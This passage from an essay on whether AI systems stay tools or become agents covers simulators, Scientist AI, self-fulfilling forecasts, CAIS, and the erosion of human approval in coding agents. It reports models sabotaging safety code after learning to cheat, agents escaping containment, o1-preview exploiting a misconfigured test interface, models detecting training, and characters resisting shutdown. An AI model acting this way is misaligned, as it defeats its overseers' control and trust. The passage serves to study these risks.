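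Another objection is that the distinction may not matter for safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues agree in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a model of human text is not goal-directed in itself. They add that a program can put a goal in the prompt at every step and carry out whatever the model predicts a person with that goal would write. If the resulting character resists being switched off, its operators have the same problem whether the resistance belongs to the character or the model.

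The simulator account is harder to apply once developers have turned a base model into an assistant by training it on examples of helpful answers and then by reinforcement learning. In one sense, though, the account has held up fairly well. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, but it no longer suggested that a malicious character had written it. OpenAI researchers later found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" that they could use to increase or reduce this behaviour.

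An experiment with reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then tried to sabotage code meant for safety research in 12% of trials, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the training prompts stated that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have learned different things depending on what cheating implied about the character it was playing. In February 2026 three other Anthropic researchers defended a version of Janus's account, in which assistant training selects and refines one character from the many a base model can produce. They left open whether the character accounts for all of the model's goals, and whether it will still do so as reinforcement learning increases.

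There is good reason to doubt that a model will remain distinct from the character it simulates under reinforcement learning. This training changes the model whenever its character succeeds, unlike the laws of physics, which stay the same when a general wins a battle. As training continues, the model itself is increasingly shaped by selection for results. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Those agents were not base models, so the incidents are poor evidence that prediction alone produces goals.

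### Reading the network instead of using its answers

If the danger lies in acting on a network's output, one response is never to act on it. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, suggested using a trained model as a microscope, an idea Hubinger described in 2019 and 2020. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to check that it is not an optimizer and to find out what it has learned. People would apply that knowledge themselves. Because the model would never make recommendations, it could not distort them.

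Lisa Schut and co-authors came close to this in a 2025 study of the chess program AlphaZero. They searched its activations for concepts that were missing from human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then all did better on new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the gain. It shows that people can learn from a network's internals, but it doesn't show that a pure predictor is safe, because AlphaZero learned by playing to win.

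The larger difficulty is that much of what a network learns may not fit into human concepts. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but guesses where the water will go using a quick intuition that may be impossible to put into words. The grandmasters had a similar problem, since they learned from positions and moves rather than from a written rule. Ruling out a hidden optimizer is harder still, because researchers would have to understand nearly all of a network, while understanding only part of it is enough to learn something useful.

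### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to use a predictor's answers while training it in a way that keeps it from acquiring goals. He and his co-authors call the design Scientist AI, and it has two parts. A *world model* proposes causal theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. An *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories.

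Scientist AI's developers divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence, but its only action is to report a probability. To keep goals out, the developers train it on a fixed body of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. *The Scientist AI*, a later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes each of the three as a matter of degree, so limiting two of them reduces agency without necessarily eliminating it.

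The design is also meant to keep the system from producing characters, as a base model does. Before training, software would rewrite each document as a record that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" would become "this website stated that the Earth is flat", and the system would separately estimate whether the Earth is flat. It would then treat a speech by someone afraid of dying as evidence about the speaker, not as a pattern to continue.

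Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, as Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported. Its main result so far is a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a safety filter would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They prove that, under their assumptions,

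probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones of about equal accuracy, whatever that accuracy is. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

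The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would almost never produce. The case for a small C is that training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are weakest against a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective could produce all the false reassurances, so they would not be independent errors. And if search helps a network predict, training favours networks that search, though not necessarily ones with harmful aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make consistent errors on safety questions, which training penalises, or reveal its strategy in its explanations. They accept that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

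In 2025 they had also argued that hidden goals make a theory longer, and that 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to make a network shorter. These claims are compatible because the first is about theories in the world model and the second is about the network's own procedure. So a preference for short theories does not prevent search from arising in the inference machine.

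There is little experimental evidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The step that rewrites documents exists only as a list of requirements. Current language models cannot stand in for the finished system. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that these models' probability estimates break simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

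LawZero has also run an experiment on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations during one sentence and asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered perfectly, and some could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. One kind is common in training and the other sometimes occurs in use, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained, which a deceptive mesa-optimizer would need to do.

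### Asking the predictor what to do next

Someone could also attach Tallinn's "master" program to Scientist AI. The program would repeatedly query Scientist AI about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, then carry out the answer. The predictor has no memory, but the program would supply one by adding each result to the next query. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 and proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI check each query and answer, and block any whose probability of harm is too high. They added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

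The filter helps only if the person running the loop leaves it in place, and the 2026 proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero now intends to build such agents itself, with the predictor as their safeguard. In a 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether the design was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated. Bengio agreed and said this was partly because of how he had presented it. This leaves the narrower claim that the predictor adds no goals of its own to those its users give it.

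### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can affect the world even if nobody puts it in a loop, because people react to its forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's depositors read a forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 95%. The penalty below is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

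| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both accurate and score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the world in which the bank survives. Scoring forecasts on accuracy can even favour the world in which it fails. If a forecast of 99% made a run 99% likely, its penalty would be only about 0.01, and a developer who kept whichever predictor scored best after release would be selecting for bank runs. The rule against a predictor learning from the effects of its own forecasts removes that selection pressure, but it does not determine whether to publish 5% or 95%.

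In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That question has only one answer, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. For example, a bank run might have a 60% chance of happening if nobody sees the forecast, but a 95% chance once the 60% figure is published. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the forecast would do harm.

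The 2026 paper takes the reaction into account directly. A forecast q for an event y, given circumstances x, should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that the system actually publishes q. In the example both 5% and 95% satisfy this condition. Separate software then chooses between them by rules that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. It would publish 5%. The preference for a solvent bank has not disappeared, but it is now in a rule that an auditor can read.

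Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose a warning makes the bank's owners add money, so that a forecast of 50% or more lowers the chance of a run to 5%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 95%. The software may publish the closest forecast, 50%, but it would still be wrong by 45 percentage points. It could also publish nothing, which the safety filter treats as the cautious choice, but if depositors are used to a daily forecast, its absence might start a run.

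## Whether tools are turned into agents in use

Even a program with no goals of its own does an agent's work if its users carry out every answer without checking it, or attach software that does so for them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that competition will push people to do this. He claimed that agents are worth more economically because they don't have to wait for anyone's approval, and that a system able to choose its own actions will be more intelligent, so a tool will do worse than an agent even at pure prediction.

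### The cost of waiting for approval

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes to prepare a plan and a person takes 10 minutes to review it, and engineers then cut the program's time to one minute.

| | Total time | Review's share of the time | Effect of dropping the review |
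|---|---|---|---|
| Program takes 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 14% | 1.2 times faster |
| Program takes 1 minute | 11 minutes | 91% | 11 times faster |

A slow reviewer may still be worth having if the review improves the result, but that benefit can disappear. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

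The calculation in the table leaves out the time lost to errors. Suppose review catches a serious error in one plan out of 100, and each error would take 50 hours to repair. Review then takes 10 minutes per plan and saves an average of 30, so it is worth keeping however fast the program gets. If the program improves until only one plan in 1,000 contains such an error, review saves an average of only three minutes per plan, and a firm has a reason to drop it. Rare disasters are harder to weigh, because a firm that skips review gains every day and may go years without a loss. The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could afford to have many people in the loop.

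People can also supervise a program without approving each step. In his 2019 report, Drexler distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it. If each review took ten minutes, a reviewer who read one plan in ten would add an average of one minute per plan. That would remove most of the delay, but also most of the chance of stopping any particular bad plan.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

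The claim about intelligence is less intuitive. Gwern argues that a predictor also faces decisions, and that it predicts better if it can learn to make them well. He finds such decisions at several levels:

| Level | What the system can choose |
|---|---|
| Within one computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to look up |
| During training | How far to adjust each parameter, which examples to study next |
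| Collecting data | Which new examples to ask for |
| Designing the network | Its size, structure and training settings |
| In the outside world | Which experiments to run, which moves to try |

A standard toy problem shows how much a system can gain by choosing its data, a method called active learning. The correct label changes from "no" to "yes" at some point between 0 and 1, and a program has to locate that boundary from labeled points. To get within ε of it, the program needs on the order of 1/ε labels if the points are random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it always queries the middle of the remaining interval. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels compared with 10.

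Yet a program that asks for labels and reports an answer is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, which allowed a tool to recommend collecting more data. Every modern language model, including base models, chooses which parts of its input to focus on, and that is even less like acting in the world. The evidence for choice at the inner levels is strong, but the danger Karnofsky had in mind comes almost entirely from the last row of the table.

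Gwern's main example for the last row is AlphaGo, a Go program that reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Human records also leave out mistakes that no competent player makes, so a program trained only on those records may respond badly when an opponent makes one. But AlphaGo practised in a simulated game, and people can use such a network as an adviser once its training is over, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. A system may therefore need to act while learning a skill but not afterwards. This helps less with skills that nobody can simulate well, such as negotiating, which a system might have to practise on real people.

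Gwern also gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. Let T be the set of policies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) the value of a policy π. Then

max over π in A of V(π) ≥ max over π in T of V(π)

He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. He also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent.

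The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may find neither. By the same reasoning,

min over π in A of V(π) ≤ min over π in T of V(π)

so the worst agent is at least as bad as the worst tool, which matters to a developer who can't tell beforehand what training will produce. V would also have to include harm to everyone affected, whereas a company comparing two products may count only the harm it has to pay for. Finally, the proof assumes that people treat both systems alike. A hospital might give patient records to a program that can only answer questions, and refuse them to one that can send email.

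### When the product learns from its users

A tool may also become part of an agent without any change to what the user sees. Gwern argues this about Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and the company collects data on the result. He calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent". The causal test of Kenton and colleagues supports him if the company that keeps revising the code counts as part of the system.

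YouTube provides firmer evidence. Its recommender had predicted which video a user would watch next. The company replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Both systems only displayed suggestions, and users chose what to watch, but the new one was trained on its influence over people, and YouTube had a commercial reason to prefer it.

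### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler expected a different outcome. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of task-focused systems, whose services include developing new ones. Agents are one class of product among many, which customers can have where they are useful, but progress doesn't depend on them.

Drexler described rapid progress as the automation of research and development, whereas earlier writers had often imagined an agent rewriting itself. For example, one system might propose a design while others train and test it, and the result could be a better translation program that plays no further part in research. Progress can then accelerate without any system modifying itself.

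Drexler also argued that a collection of services need not act like one agent with one utility function, even if every service is perfectly rational. For instance, two services that share a computer might each reserve extra memory in case the other does, until both run slowly. A single agent that valued both jobs would avoid this. But the argument gives limited comfort, because the collection in this example does harm that neither service aims at. Drexler accepted that a system of services could drift towards acquiring resources, much as a plant grows towards light, without any agent that wants them.

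Two researchers who commented on the model in 2019 doubted that separate services would stay competitive. Rohin Shah found much of the model plausible, but thought that a single system trained as a whole might eventually outperform modules that have to pass their results to one another. Richard Ngo later argued in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that a developer can't train a system to run a company by letting it run thousands of companies for years, so such jobs call for a system that carries over general skills from other tasks.

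Language models supported the critics on this point. Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems, but one model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. This, he acknowledged, made general agents easier to build than he had thought, though he still saw no compelling reason to build them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, compares AI projects to large undertakings by institutions. Several models propose rival plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems carry out the parts with fixed budgets and limited authority. Drexler argues that deadlines and budgets push a system to use fewer resources, so he sees no need for an autonomous agent with open-ended goals.

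### What developers have built since 2023

For some years the evidence favoured neither side. In April 2023 Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison answered that both camps had been fairly wrong, because the systems of the day were far more general than the tool camp had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo thought the field was already heading towards agents, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

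They changed well before his deadline. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Globaia reports that this length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. These figures measure what models can do alone, not what people let them do. The Decoder reported that Anthropic saw a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

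Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tend to give it more freedom to act as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the individual actions they are asked about, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most individual and team subscribers so that they are no longer asked to approve each action. Instead, a separate program checks the actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

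Anthropic published these figures to justify that change, and approving 97% of actions may be sensible if nearly all of them are harmless. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Users still judge the program's plans, then, but have largely stopped judging each step. In this mode, Claude Code is a tool while it plans but becomes an agent when it carries out the plan.

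Use of agents has grown quickly. A study by Anthropic of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reports that the share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate doesn't measure how much work agents did.

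These products partly fit both predictions. As Drexler expected, a coding agent usually takes a task, finishes it and stops, and its parameters don't change while it works. AI Prospects describes "agentic" workflows as a way of organising task-focused behaviour. But as Gwern expected, developers use reinforcement learning to train the underlying models to act, and users stop approving steps when approval slows them down.

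Drexler's claim about bounded tasks has held up less well. A bounded task limits the result a system aims at, but not necessarily the means. If a system has a 99% chance of finishing a job, it might reach 99.9% by bypassing a permission check or taking over a spare computer. Its objective gives it a reason to avoid such steps only if someone has built in a large enough penalty for them. OpenAI described an early case in its 2024 system card for the o1 models. In a hacking test, o1-preview had to steal a secret text from a server that had failed to start. It found a misconfigured interface to the software running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text.

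Some tools have nevertheless succeeded without being turned into agents. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began consulting Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025, and its forecasts of storms' paths were among the most accurate of that Atlantic season. Amdahl's law gives little reason to remove the forecaster here, because the center normally issues its full forecasts every six hours and a forecaster's review takes up only part of that time. The ability to act would also add little to the model, since no program can change a hurricane's path. The consequential actions are evacuations, for which public officials are accountable. In programming, by contrast, an agent can carry out every step itself, and many steps are easy to undo.

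### Whether rules could keep AI as a tool

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, whatever its capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to limit that choice. It argued for tools in its newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, and in September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

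Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turned the idea into detailed rules. He is now the institute's chief executive, but wrote the essay as a statement of his own views. He defines AGI as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence together, and treats controllable systems that lack this combination as tool AI. This is broader than Karnofsky's definition, because it includes narrow agents that act without approval. Aguirre would regulate systems by how many of the three properties they have:

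| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch, among other conditions |
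| Above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. The caps on computation are 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use, and only an international agreement could lift them. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be strictly liable, paying for harm even if they had not been negligent. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

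Anyone can make a passive system active by adding a loop, as Tallinn pointed out in 2011. Aguirre's wording covers this case. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much oversight, and a passive system must stay passive "even under modest modification". But he concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, an expert-level language model that only answers questions would fall under the same rules as an agent, and the rules would separate narrow or weak systems from strong general ones rather than tools from agents. Aguirre suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but either would give up much of what Karnofsky wanted a tool for.

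Restricting only agents would leave a different gap. *LLMs as a planning overhang* points out that an agent that plans badly could query a language model that plans well. The first agent anyone built, legally or not, could then draw on years of progress in harmless planners.

Competition makes any such rule hard to keep, since a company or country that breaks it may gain an advantage over those that comply. Aguirre proposes that the United States and China each decide against superintelligence in their own interest, and then verify compliance through the few companies that make advanced chips. This could bind the companies that train the largest models, although he accepts that better algorithms might force regulators to lower the caps. It would do much less to stop people from building a loop around an existing model. In the 2023 discussion that Ben West started, the commenter RobertM observed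 that if a laboratory doesn't give its model the means to act, people on the internet quickly do so.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least watch for such loops and stop them. It can't once people run copies from published parameters on their own machines. Aguirre would therefore give open models no exemption and have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. On that assumption, regulators would have to judge a model before its release by the most autonomous system someone could easily build from it.
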